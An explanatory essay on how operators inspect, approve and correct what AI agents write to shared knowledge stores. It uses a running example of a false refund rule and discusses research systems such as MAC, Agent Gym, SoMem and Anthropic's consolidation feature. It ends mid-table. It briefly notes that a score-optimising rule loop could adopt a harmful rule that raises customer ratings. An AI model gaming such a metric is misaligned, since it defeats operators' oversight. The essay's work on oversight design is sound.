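# Inspecting and correcting what AI agents learn through shared knowledge stores

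## How an agent learns through a store that people can read

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a task. It usually consists of a language model and tools such as a search function, a code runner or access to a payment system. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. These don't change afterwards, and by default nothing carries over from one task to the next. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, which documents a service on which companies run agents, explains that each session (one run of an agent, from the start of a task to its end) starts with a fresh context, and that whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends.

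An agent can get better at its work while its weights stay fixed by writing down what it finds out and reading it again before a later task. It writes to a knowledge store, a collection of entries outside the model that outlasts the session and that one or more agents read and may write. In many systems the entries are ordinary text, so the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does) can also read and change them.

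### The cycle

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without a store, the assistant rediscovers the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. With a store, the system records Friday's failed attempt. The agent, or another model running after hours, then uses that record to note in an entry that the fix breaks the build. On Monday, a retrieval step selects the entry and adds it to the model's input along with the new task, and the agent tries something else. The outcome of that attempt can also become an entry.

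An agent has to retrieve selected entries because a store soon outgrows what a model can usefully read at once. One store in Anthropic's service can hold 10,000 entries. Some systems search for entries similar in meaning to the task, some match keywords, and some let the agent choose which files to open. An entry may be a full log of an earlier task or a one-line rule drawn from many logs.

Du cites results from MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks build on one another over several sessions. Agents that actively managed a memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while a baseline that relied only on a long context window completed roughly 45%.

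The same cycle also passes on mistakes. Suppose a retailer has forty customer-service agents that share one store and run a total of 400 sessions a day. One agent writes the entry "refunds under $500 need no approval", but the true limit is $50. The agent may have misread a policy page or mistaken one manager's exception for a rule. The next morning, a customer asks another agent for a $180 refund. That agent retrieves the entry and pays the refund without seeking approval.

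*O teu agente sonha?*, a column in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, sketches nearly the same accident. An agent mistakes a commercial exception for a rule and records it in shared memory, and a day later other agents apply it to every customer. Sharing also speeds up the repair. If someone at the retailer changes 500 to 50, all forty agents will find the right figure the next time they consult the entry.

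### The formula

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, define a class of agents that improve by accumulating, retrieving and exploiting past experience, with no change to the model's parameters. Slightly simplified, their formula for such an agent is:

y = π_θ(x, M(x))

Here x is the task, such as the customer's message asking for $180. M is the whole store, and M(x) stands for the entries retrieved for this task. The weights are θ (theta), and π (pi) is the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule that turns an input into an output. π has the subscript θ because the weights determine the rule. The output y may be a reply to the customer or an action such as a payment. In the full version, Zhao and colleagues split M(x) into raw logs and condensed lessons, and join both to the task as a single input. The model therefore receives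 an entry as text, just as it receives the customer's words.

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the repository, M, from the part of it that an agent has before it at a given step, M(x). The distinction matters in practice because an entry that retrieval never selects has no direct effect on y. For example, the false refund rule does no harm in a session about a lost parcel unless retrieval selects it and the agent uses it.

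The formula also narrows the search for a cause when an agent's behaviour changes. Suppose an agent referred a $180 refund to a manager on Monday and paid an identical one on Tuesday. If x and θ are the same, the difference must come from M(x) or from chance, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. But Luo and colleagues include a fixed system instruction among the inputs, and someone may have edited it overnight. A supplier who upgrades the model also replaces θ altogether. Even when a model is shown an entry, it may not act on it.

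So far the formula covers only reading. Du adds an equation for the writing half of the cycle:

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

The subscript t counts steps. The procedure U produces the store at the next step, M_{t+1}, from the present store, the input x, the agent's action a (the y of the first formula), the feedback o from the environment, and any reward-like signal r, such as a customer's rating. Du stresses that, besides appending, a well-designed U summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

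Together, the two equations form a loop in which entries shape the decisions that produce later entries. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. At the retailer, each unapproved refund that goes through without complaint leaves a log in which the false rule appears to have worked. A later summarising pass could treat those logs as evidence for the rule.

### What training leaves behind

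The retailer could instead have trained the model on a month of customer-service transcripts. Training compares the model's output with the transcripts, adjusts very many weights by tiny amounts, and repeats this over the whole set. If the transcripts had contained the $500 mistake, the model might well have learned it. But nobody could have found the mistake by reading the weights θ, because training doesn't produce a list of what the model learned.

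An operator could discover the mistake only by testing the model on refund requests, and would have to suspect refunds first. Removing it would take further training, then more tests to check that the training had not caused other problems. With a store, somebody can read through the entries and notice one that looks wrong, even on a subject nobody had thought to test.

The list is partial, though, because it covers only what agents wrote after they started work. Anything the model learned earlier, including any general notion of how shops handle refunds, stays in the weights and doesn't appear in any entry. A readable store can also become disorganized. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), describes files that accumulate a mix of current guidance, old decisions, debugging notes and speculation, which makes the contents harder to trust even though the format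 remains transparent.

### Stores in use in 2026

Several widely used products now work this way. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the model writes notes for itself based on a user's corrections and preferences, and Claude Code loads them at the start of every conversation, a feature Anthropic calls auto memory. AAIF lists others, including OpenClaw, which keeps its persistent memory partly in files; LangGraph, which offers stores that carry facts and preferences between conversation threads; and Mem0, which has an organisational layer for context that several agents or teams share.

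Stores shared by groups of agents are newer. Anthropic's service, still in beta, lets several agents work on one store at the same time. Its launch post, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, names four companies that use it. Netflix's agents carry human corrections from one session into later ones, where staff previously updated prompts by hand. Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors and 27% lower cost. These are customers' own figures in a vendor's announcement that doesn't explain how they were measured, so the post is better evidence that companies use the service than that it helps them.

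On 3 December 2026 Salesforce announced Agent Memory. Dotson (2026) reports in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* that the product captures information that comes up between agents, employees and customers. In one example, a customer tells a sales agent that the company plans to expand into Europe, and a marketing agent can use that later. AAIF is cautious about shared memory because it judges the evidence to be stronger on research and early systems than on established practice.

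### Where a person can step in

An operator can intervene in the cycle before an agent writes, in the store itself, at retrieval, or at the action.

The simplest way to control entries before they are written is to deny agents write access. In Anthropic's service, a session's access to a store is either read-and-write or read-only, and the file system rejects writes to a read-only store. A less strict option is to let agents propose entries and hold them until someone or something has checked them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a quarantined tier, where a validation step either promotes an entry to the live store or rejects it. A supervisor at the retailer who saw "under $500" in a queue of proposals could have deleted it before any other agent read it.

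Once an entry is live, the operator can work on it directly in the store. Anthropic's service lets people list, read, rewrite and delete entries. It also keeps an unalterable version of each change for at least 30 days, so people can see who changed what and when. People can also add entries before the agents start work, as the retailer could have done with its real refund policy.

At retrieval, the operator can keep an entry from reaching a particular session without moving or deleting it. When the session begins, the operator has to choose which stores to attach, up to eight in Anthropic's service. The agent then picks which files to read in those stores. The operator's control is therefore coarse, but the retailer could put billing rules in a separate store and attach it only to the agents that handle payments.

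The last place where people can exercise control is the agent's action. Control works differently there, because an entry is only text that the model reads and cannot force it to do anything. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the model treats its memory files as context, not enforced configuration, and anyone who must block an action should use a hook, which is code that runs before a tool call and can stop it. Salesforce announced a similar control alongside its memory product. The company's chief marketing officer, Desiree Motamedi, described an agent that may draft an email but cannot send it until she has reviewed it.

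If the retailer's payment system had blocked every refund above $50 that lacked a manager's approval, the retailer would not have paid out the $180, whatever the knowledge store contained. But the false entry would have remained in the store, and agents would have kept promising customers refunds that the system then blocked.

### More work on accumulating than on governing

Research has not covered these places evenly. Ding and colleagues surveyed what they call always-on agents, whose behaviour depends on state kept from earlier sessions. This state can include permissions, credentials and unfinished tasks as well as a knowledge store. The researchers coded 435 works by the stages of the cycle each one deals with. A work can count under several stages, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

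| Stage | What happens | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Select entries for a task | 269 | 62% |
| Write | Put an entry into the store | 200 | 46% |
| Act | Use entries in a decision | 141 | 32% |
| Organise | Index, link or summarise entries | 128 | 29% |
| Update | Replace an entry with a newer one | 127 | 29% |
| Audit | Reconstruct which entries led to an action | 88 | 20% |
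| Validate | Check an entry before it takes effect | 87 | 20% |
| Observe | Decide what is worth noting | 68 | 16% |
| Forget | Delete an entry and its copies | 66 | 15% |
| Roll back | Undo a bad entry or its effects | 27 | 6% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that the literature concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, and their counts support this for the works they coded. They call the collection a scoped map and not a census, so the percentages do not describe the whole field. However, the sample is biased against their conclusion, because most of their search rounds looked for work on rollback, deletion, permissions and similar topics. Those rounds enlarged the collection more than fourfold but raised the share of governance work only from about a sixth to about a third. A second person coded 236 of the works blind, and the two coders' agreement on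 the stages was 0.82.

The table doesn't fit the slogan exactly. Deciding what to note is part of accumulating, but only 68 works deal with it. The imbalance is also shrinking. The share of each year's works that touches on forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, although 2026 is incomplete.

The count covers papers, not products. Anthropic's service, for example, already lets an operator recover an earlier version of an entry by writing its text back. Ding and colleagues use "rollback" more broadly. Their 27 works include some that restore a stored fact, some that repair a half-finished workflow, and some that undo an effect in the outside world, which they believe is the rarest kind. None of the 435 papers reports how often recovery from a corrupted store succeeded or what resources it took. At the retailer, restoring the entry to $50 takes a minute but doesn't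 reverse the refunds that agents have already paid into customers' accounts.

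## Choosing the form in which learning is kept

To undo the false refund rule, an operator first has to find it. How hard that is depends on the form in which the agent stored it. The retailer's store held a one-line entry, but it could have held the log of the session where the agent got the idea, a numbered rule, a piece of code, or a page about refunds with the idea worked into it.

| Form | What a reader sees | What a person can edit | What a small edit does |
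|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record (log) | What the agent saw and did, in order, with much that doesn't matter | The text, though an altered log is no longer a true record | Little, because similar logs stay as they were |
| Condensed lesson | One claim, often without its conditions or evidence | Any word | Can change every later task that retrieves the lesson |
| If-then rule | A condition and what follows from it | The condition, the consequence or the whole rule | Changes the cases that meet the condition, and any rules that build on the result |
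| Executable procedure | Code, which programmers can read | Any line | Takes effect on every run; one slip can break it |
| Linked wiki page | A summary of a topic, with links | Text and links | Corrects that page, but not other pages that repeat the claim |
| Numerical vector | A list of numbers with no meaning to a person | In practice, only the whole vector | Shifts what the system retrieves, in ways that are hard to foresee |
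| Weights | Billions of numbers | In practice, only through more training | May alter unrelated behaviour |

An executable procedure is a small program that an agent saves for reuse, such as a function that pays any refund below a limit. A programmer can see the limit in the code and change it. The change applies to every later run, because the computer executes the code however the model interprets the refund policy, though the model still decides whether to call the function.

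Vectors mostly serve retrieval. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system converts a new request in the same way and picks the entries whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between an entry's vector u and the request's vector v, u·v / (|u||v|), which reaches 1 when both point in the same direction. Most stores keep the readable text beside the vector, and an operator who rewrites the text should have the system recompute the vector so that retrieval doesn't keep matching the old wording.

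### The refund error in three forms

Suppose the agent mistook a manager's exception for a rule. A raw record of that session might read:

> 14:02 A customer requests a $480 refund for a water-damaged sofa. 14:03 The agent opens the refund policy, which says a manager must approve refunds above $50. 14:06 The agent forwards the request to the manager. 14:11 The manager approves it and adds that flood-damaged stock under $500 needs no further approval this week. 14:12 The agent pays the $480.

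As a condensed lesson, the same experience becomes:

> Refunds under $500 need no approval.

And as an if-then rule:

> Rule 12. IF a customer requests a refund AND the amount is under $500, THEN pay it without approval.

A reviewer who knows the $50 limit will notice the mistake in the lesson at once, but other reviewers will find no sign of it, because the lesson has dropped "flood-damaged", "this week" and any mention of the manager.

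The if-then rule has lost the same conditions, but its fixed layout allows a mechanical check. Suppose the rule base also contains a Rule 4, which sends refunds above $50 to a manager. Both rules apply to a $180 request, and they lead to opposite actions. A simple program can find and flag such pairs, though it can't tell which rule is right.

Every line of the log is true, so a reviewer has no error to notice or delete. The mistake arises only when an agent generalises from the log. If the store keeps only logs, each later agent that retrieves this one may make the same mistake while a customer waits. But only the log has the evidence that would settle an argument about the limit.

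Reading logs also takes far longer than reading lessons. At two minutes each, the retailer's 400 daily sessions would take a reviewer more than thirteen hours, while ten lessons drawn from them would take a few minutes. But condensing logs into lessons loses detail. Thoughtworks' *Understanding the context development lifecycle* lists common failures that include an agent reading a policy but missing its exception, and an agent losing the one detail that mattered when software compressed its history. The choice of form also affects the agents, since Zhao and colleagues found that agents rely more on raw records than on condensed lessons.

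A lesson can keep its conditions and still be short. "Flood-damaged stock, week of 4 May only: refunds under $500 need no further approval (manager's message, session 2217)" takes a few seconds longer to read than the rule alone, but a reviewer can check it. In *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, Thomas similarly recommends separating confirmed decisions from guesses, dating whatever may change, and keeping the document that justifies a rule. AAIF suggests keeping approved instructions apart from temporary working notes, so that people can still see what an agent carries forward.

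### Rules that an expert could trace and repair

If-then rules have the longest history of these readable forms. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, programs that used many hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's judgement. One of the best known was MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics based on a doctor's answers to questions about a patient with an infection. In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) examined how well such rules suited a program that doctors would consult.

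A typical MYCIN rule, number 50, helped classify bacteria. If the organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient had caught the infection in hospital, there was evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. Many rules also included a number for the strength of the evidence.

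The rules were stored in a knowledge base, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them by working backwards. To identify an organism, the engine looked up rules with conclusions about identity, then rules that could establish their conditions, and asked the doctor questions along the way.

Randall Davis wrote the program TEIRESIAS to help medical experts correct MYCIN without knowing how to program. His *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) includes a full trace of one repair. MYCIN had named E. coli and Pseudomonas as likely causes of a patient's blood infection. The expert replied that Pseudomonas was wrong and that Klebsiella and Proteus were missing.

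TEIRESIAS had kept a detailed record of the consultation. It first displayed Rule 184, which had led to Pseudomonas. Under that rule, if an organism is a gram-negative rod of unknown category that can live with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is Pseudomonas. The expert accepted the rule but said the category should not have been unknown, because MYCIN should have concluded that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae.

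TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have led to that conclusion and starred the condition that made each one fail. Rule 50, for example, had failed because the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. The expert judged both rules correct and agreed that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule had to be missing.

The expert typed a rule in English. The program misread it, turning each of his two lines into two conditions, and he fixed this in an editor. TEIRESIAS also compared the draft with existing rules on the same subject. Most of those rules had a condition about where the organism had entered the body, so the program proposed adding one, and the expert accepted it. The finished Rule 383 gave strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae if the patient had a primary blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the organism had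 entered through the gut.

TEIRESIAS reran the case with the answers it had saved, and MYCIN now listed E. coli, Klebsiella and Proteus. One new rule had removed three errors, because once the category was known, Rule 184 no longer applied and another rule that depended on the category could add the two missing bacteria.

The program also stored the author, the date, the patient and the expert's reason for the change. Davis explains that MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make little sense, and wondered why anyone had added it.

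Davis staged the fault by deleting an existing rule, chosen because its repair would demonstrate many of the program's features. TEIRESIAS recorded the author of the new rule as "Dr. Davis", so the trace doesn't show how a physician who had not built the system would have managed. The new rule could correct three conclusions for one patient and still introduce errors for others. The rerun could not have revealed such errors because it covered only the patient whose case had exposed the original fault.

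The tracing worked so well because MYCIN's engine reached its conclusions only by applying rules. A language model that reads Rule 12 combines it with what it learned in training, and the system does not record whether the rule decided the outcome. The retailer could adopt MYCIN's rule format, but that would not let it trace outcomes back to rules as MYCIN could.

### MAC: rules drawn from observed errors

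TEIRESIAS relied on a person to supply the missing rule. Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, use language models instead. Their system learns a "constitution", an ordered list of rules in plain English, from examples with known correct answers. They tested it mainly on marking private information in documents, where organisations differ on what counts as private.

The list starts empty, and four agents build it up in a loop:

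1. The annotator reads a batch of eight documents together with the current rules and marks what it takes to be private.
2. Ordinary code compares the marks with the correct answers and collects the errors, both missed passages and wrongly marked ones, with some of the surrounding text.
3. A decision agent studies the errors and the rules. It chooses to add, edit or remove a rule, and gives a reason.
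4. To add a rule, a creator agent drafts it. To change one, an editor agent rewrites that rule and leaves the others alone.
5. The annotator repeats the same batch with the altered list. If the score rises, the change stays. If not, the system retries a few times with more randomness in the model's output, and then goes back to the old list.

From time to time the system also scores the list on separate validation documents, and it keeps the best version it has seen. In symbols, with the fixed task prompt left out, it searches for

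C* = argmax_C μ(A_θ(D_val; C), Y*_val)

C is a list of rules, and C* is the best such list. A_θ is the annotator with fixed weights θ, D_val is the set of validation documents, Y*_val is the set of correct answers for them, and μ is the score. For this task, μ is F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of marks that are right and recall R is the share of private passages found.

The finished lists average nine rules. One legal rule marks a specific date as private when it belongs to a personal event such as a birth or a death, and gives "on a day in June" as an example of a phrase to leave unmarked. A healthcare rule marks subtypes of heart failure in a patient's history but leaves generic conditions unmarked. A privacy officer might question why a plain diagnosis of diabetes should stay visible, and could rewrite that rule without changing the others.

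MAC reached an F1 of 67.3 on legal documents with a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 50.1 for GEPA, a method that rewrites the whole prompt as free text. On healthcare documents, MAC scored only 26.7 but still beat both rival prompt-writing methods. Each test set had 16 documents. In a separate test of tool calling, learned rules raised a smaller model's accuracy from 82% to 87.5%.

On legal documents, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0 with MAC's learned rules and 56.6 with fine-tuning (further training of the weights). These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that MAC is comparable to fine-tuning with no change to parameters. A variant called MAC+ reached 59.0, but it fine-tunes the agents themselves, so part of what it learns goes into the weights.

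Another variant, reMAC, gives the annotator the rules plus a few labelled examples retrieved from the training documents. In healthcare, five similar examples raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 16.3 to 49.6, so the rules had evidently left out much of what the documents contained. In finance, the same model went from 48.5 to 50.0 with five similar examples and did slightly worse with one or three. Rules seem to lose the most information in fields with many fine distinctions, such as healthcare, where the dataset has 49 types of private information.

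Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that longer lists are harder to audit and that a new rule may conflict with old ones. They ran no study with human auditors, so the claim that people can check these lists is based only on the lists' format. They also warn that the loop optimises whatever the score measures. If the retailer scored its agents by customer ratings, "pay refunds under $500 without approval" would probably pass step 5 easily.

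### Anthropic's four layers

A store can keep what agents learn in several forms at once. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, describes one such design. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* lists its four layers as session logs, memory notes, knowledge representations such as a wiki, and text that the system injects into a session.

The logs accumulate while the agent works. The agent also writes notes during a session, when it has to guess what will matter later. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, describes how Anthropic's models differed in their note-taking during a test where they answered a series of database questions and learned the correct answer after each one. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unverified guesses. Most entries by Opus 5, a later model, contained a rule and how it had been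 confirmed, the answers to earlier questions, and warnings about pitfalls.

Including evidence in a note helps readers even when the note's conclusion is doubtful. In the video game Pokémon Red, one model failed seven times in a row to catch an easy creature, changed the timing of its button presses, and succeeded. It then recorded a rule to change the timing after three failures, because doing so had worked immediately. Catches depend partly on chance, and a reader can see that the rule rests on a single success.

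Anthropic compared two models after about 10,000 steps of the same game, which measures progress in badges. Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge and written 413 files, with close to a million characters according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026). Fable 5 had won four badges and written ten files, with about 43,000 characters. It had recorded plans and tested rules and left out whatever the screen already showed. Thomas points out that the comparison covers only one run per model and was reported by the manufacturer. Fable 5 is also a much newer model and might have played better whatever notes it kept, but its ten files are easier for a reviewer to read than Sonnet 3.7's 413.

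Between sessions, a model can consolidate the store by rereading the logs and notes and rewriting it, which Anthropic calls "dreaming". In another Pokémon run, the agent had noted that a building near a mountain was on the east side, when it was on the west. Relying on the note, it fell down the same one-way ledge three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a consolidation pass, in which the model compared the same notes with the session log and corrected the mistake. With the new note, the agent got through. If Anthropic had kept only the notes, the model would have had nothing to check them against.

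Consolidation can also produce a wiki, a set of linked pages in which the model gathers what it knows about each topic. In a similar design that AAIF describes, the original sources stay unchanged, and a separate file contains the model's instructions for maintaining the pages. Anthropic had its agents build a wiki from about 350,000 internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought, and then tested an agent with 25 questions. 机器之心 reports that answers met 53% of the marking criteria when the agent could only search the documents, at most 48% when it had only the wiki, and 61% when it had both.

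A wiki can end up longer than its sources or leave out facts that readers need. In one legal task, agents turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes. In another, several agents summarised contract terms in one shared table, overwrote one another's work and left terms out. A brief based on that wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic then let the model revise its own instructions for building wikis. Under the new instructions, each contract had its own page, where a single agent quoted the terms word for word, and the score rose. Several things changed at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from quoting in full.

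The injected text is the smallest layer. The system loads it at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for it or know it exists. Claude Code, for example, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which works as an index to the rest. There are practical reasons to keep this text short. *Repository memory*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, describes loaded memory as a burden on every future session, and Claude Code's documentation warns that models follow long instruction files less reliably. Any mistake in this text also reaches every session. The retailer would want its correct refund limit here, in one line that a manager has checked, with a link to the full policy.

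## Controlling what may be written

A manager can easily check a single line about refunds that the system loads into every session, but agents write far more notes than that as they work, so the operator has to decide how those notes get into the store. The strictest choice is to let no agent write. An operator can also have agents write to a separate draft, have a person approve each entry before it goes in, or allow free writes and review them later.

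### From no writes to free writes

A store that only people can change suits facts that agents should not decide, such as the retailer's refund limit. In Anthropic's service, the operator has to request read-only access because the default is read-and-write. The documentation suggests attaching one read-only store of shared reference material to many sessions, and giving each session another store for its own notes. The drawback is that agents cannot add what they learn to the shared store. If forty agents find out that a courier has changed its claims form, somebody at the retailer still has to notice this in the logs and add it to the store.

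Agents can write as much as they like to a separate draft, which resembles Ding and colleagues' quarantined tier, and a false entry does no harm until a reviewer moves it to the live store. Reading a whole batch also lets the reviewer compare entries and see, for example, that six sessions noted the new claims form and a seventh contradicts them. But review delays useful lessons as well as bad ones. If the reviewer opens the draft only on Fridays, agents may send customers the old form all week.

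Approving each entry as it arises shortens the wait. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) describes such a design for a coding agent. The agent used to save memories on its own, and users could check them only by opening the raw memory file. Low-quality memories piled up. Now the agent drafts a memory, the chat shows that one is pending, and the user approves, edits or discards it. The company gives no figures on whether this improved what the agent remembers. Its users also know what the conversation was about because they took part in it. The retailer's agents talk to customers, who shouldn't be approving refund rules, so an employee would have to do it, after first working out what happened in the session.

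Letting agents write freely takes no staff time in advance, and every agent gets a new lesson immediately. The saved versions in Anthropic's service also identify the session behind each write, so a reviewer can later trace an entry to its source. Until that review, agents act on whatever the entry contains. If an agent writes the false refund rule on Monday morning and a reviewer reads it on Tuesday morning, about 400 sessions will have run in between. Free writing makes most sense where mistakes do little harm and are noticed quickly, as with a note on which search terms find a product. The retailer could combine arrangements by keeping refund limits read-only, requiring approval for procedures, and letting agents write freely about search terms.

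### Agent Gym: from a correction to a rule

*AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google Cloud, 2026) develops the approval route in the most detail, using the example of an agent that processes invoices. Normally, an expert who spots a mistake explains it to an engineer, who changes the agent's code or prompt, and the expert then checks the result. Agent Gym lets the expert create a correction directly, without changing the agent.

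Each invoice goes through three stages. The agent reads the documents and writes its decision to a structured file. An investigation agent then compares the decision with a plain-text book of business rules, and reports a violation only if three separate runs agree on it. A case with a compliance score under 60% stops there. Otherwise, a correction engine applies the rules experts have added so far and keeps the agent's original answer beside the corrected one.

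Ordinary code checks the conditions of these if-then rules with 21 operators, such as "equals", "contains" or "is greater than", and a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. The same file therefore always triggers the same rules. A rule can set a field to a known value, have a language model repair certain fields, or have the model finish a case that the agent abandoned too early.

Suppose the agent keeps rejecting a plumber's invoices because they lack an order number, although the plumber works under an annual contract. The expert opens one of these cases and types what is wrong. The correction then takes this path:

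1. A language model reads the comment together with the case, the existing rules and the rules book, and drafts a rule.
2. Code checks that the draft has the required structure.
3. Code tests the conditions on the plumber's invoice. If they don't match it, the model broadens them.
4. Code tests the conditions on a sample of other cases. If the rule matches any of those, the model narrows it, for instance by adding the vendor's name or a range of amounts. The cycle runs up to three times, and if unwanted matches remain, the expert gets a warning.
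5. The expert approves the rule or asks for a revision, which goes through the same checks again.
6. Before saving, code looks for duplicate identifiers, clashing priorities and overlaps with existing rules.
7. The program makes a dated backup of the whole rule base. It then saves the rule with the approver's name, the date, the cases it was designed for and the relevant section of the rules book, and logs the session.

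The language model can't skip a check, because the program enforces the cycle in code rather than through prompt instructions. However, Omran and colleagues overstate the benefit when they write that this guarantees a rule is correct before anyone approves it. The code can establish which cases in a sample a rule matches, but not that the action is right for those cases. For example, the rule would still pass if the plumber's contract had ended last month and the expert didn't know.

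Automatic narrowing can also make a rule too narrow. The program counts any other match as unwanted, so if an electrician has the same kind of contract, the model may tie the rule to the plumber's name. The expert must then repeat the correction for the electrician.

An approval step also concentrates power in the people who can approve. Omran and colleagues advise restricting access to that step and, in some cases, requiring a second approval from an administrator or senior manager. Changes to the rules book or to the agent itself need the consent of several stakeholders.

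When a rule fires so consistently that the agent itself is evidently at fault, the plan is to build the correction into the agent and retire the rule. This keeps the rule base short and stops the agent from making the mistake in the first place, but it also makes the correction harder to inspect and reverse. While the contract exception is a rule, it has an author, a date and a switch that turns it off, and the engine logs each invoice it changes. Engineers could instead write it into the agent's code or prompt, where an expert reading the rule base won't find it, or train it into the model's weights, where nobody could read it. Either way, the correction log would no longer show which invoices it affected, and reversing it would mean changing the agent again.

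Engineers could preserve some visibility by recording in the rules book each rule they move into the agent. Omran and colleagues also propose that a language model periodically inspect the finished system and describe its behaviour in plain language, so that people can compare the description with the original specification. They leave open how faithful these descriptions would be. For now, people have to move rules into the agent by hand, and the program doesn't track how well each rule performs or flag rules that are no longer used.

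The evaluation shows little more than that the parts run. A public test suite covers the operators, the actions, the structure check, the conflict check and the test on other cases, and there is one working implementation, for invoices. The framework can compare an agent's output with correct answers field by field, allowing differences of up to two cents, but the paper does not report accuracy before and after corrections or any trial with experts.

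### What a machine can check in prose

Agent Gym can test a rule on past cases because the rule's conditions are formal. Prose offers less to test, but its statements can still be linked to their evidence, as *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows. In its system, SoMem, the agent keeps its memory in linked text documents. Source records hold the original conversations, and the agent summarises them on topic pages, with a footnote to each statement giving a date and the records that support it.

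SoMem doesn't let the agent edit the live pages directly. It holds each edit in a staging area while a program checks that:

- the source records are unchanged;
- the paragraphs of the topic pages have the required structure;
- every footnote and link leads to something that exists;
- the dates are valid;
- the edit touches only permitted files.

A small file that the system loads for every question must also stay within a size limit. If the edit passes, the program installs it, repairs links that have moved, and rebuilds the timeline and the index of links. If the edit fails, the program keeps the old pages.

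These checks address errors that language models easily make when they rewrite a page, such as losing a footnote or linking to a missing paragraph, but they don't compare a statement's meaning with its source. "Refunds under $500 need no approval", with a footnote to session 2217 and the right date, would pass every check because session 2217 exists. A page would also pass if the agent dropped the words "flood-damaged" or forgot to add last week's policy change. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't guarantee correct or complete content. An optional step tests whether a factual question about the newest conversation can be answered from the memory and triggers a repair if it can't, but this catches only omissions that the question covers.

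Their experiments suggest that pages that have passed can still omit a lot. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of 1,540 questions about long conversations, the agent answered 89.0% correctly with access to both topic pages and source records. Accuracy fell to 80.3% without the source records and to 86.0% without the topic pages. The pages evidently helped, but they left out details that many questions needed. Each figure comes from a single run, and a language model marked the answers.

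### Consolidating into a new store

A consolidation pass can rewrite hundreds of entries at once, too many for anyone to approve one by one while it runs. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for the consolidation feature in its agent service, describes a pass, called a dream, that reads an existing store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions and writes its result to a second store without changing the first. The dream takes minutes or hours. The operator can then inspect the new store and either attach it to future sessions or delete it.

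The operator can review the rewrite before it takes effect because the model writes it to a separate store. If the model rewrote the live store in place, agents would start reading new entries before the reviewer had finished checking them. With two stores, agents keep using the old one while the reviewer compares the complete versions. Rejecting the new version requires no repair, since no agent has used it. The operator can also correct individual entries in the new store before attaching it, but has to edit them directly, because instructions to the dream such as "change sentence X to Y" generally have no effect.

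Comparing the old and new stores can still be laborious. When a model merges twelve notes into three pages, a program can match few of the lines, so the reviewer has to look for each old claim in the new pages. A dream begins by copying the old store, so the new version will presumably lack any lessons that agents write during the dream or the review. A retailer that takes a week to decide would have to copy that week's notes across. A dream that fails or is cancelled leaves a partly written store, which an operator should not mistake for a finished one.

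A system that allows review does not necessarily require it. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), Anthropic's May announcement of the consolidation feature, describes a choice between letting changes take effect automatically and reviewing them first. The discussion of corrections below addresses whether consolidation removes more errors than it adds.

### What approval costs

Suppose the retailer requires a person to approve every entry, and its agents' 400 daily sessions each produce an average of 1.5 proposals. At 45 seconds each, reading the 600 proposals would take 7.5 hours, one employee's whole working day.

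Reading only a fifth takes 1.5 hours and saves six, but it lets 480 proposals a day into the store unread. How much harm that does depends on how many are false. If N is the number of proposals, p the share that are false, s the share that somebody reads, chosen at random, and d the share of false proposals that a reader catches, then the number of false entries that get through is

F = N · p · (1 − s · d)

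If agents propose 600 entries a day and 2% are false, that makes 12 false entries a day. A reviewer who reads a random fifth of the proposals and catches every false one among them will stop an average of 2.4 a day, and the other 9.6 will enter the store. After thirty days, the store would contain about 288 false entries that no one has read.

The retailer could catch more false proposals by choosing which fifth to read. A program could pick out proposals that mention money, permissions or exceptions. In the table, this selection is assumed to contain eight of the twelve false proposals.

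| What a person reads | Hours a day | False entries let through, perfect reader | False entries let through, reader who catches three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposal | 7.5 | 0 | 3 |
| A random fifth | 1.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
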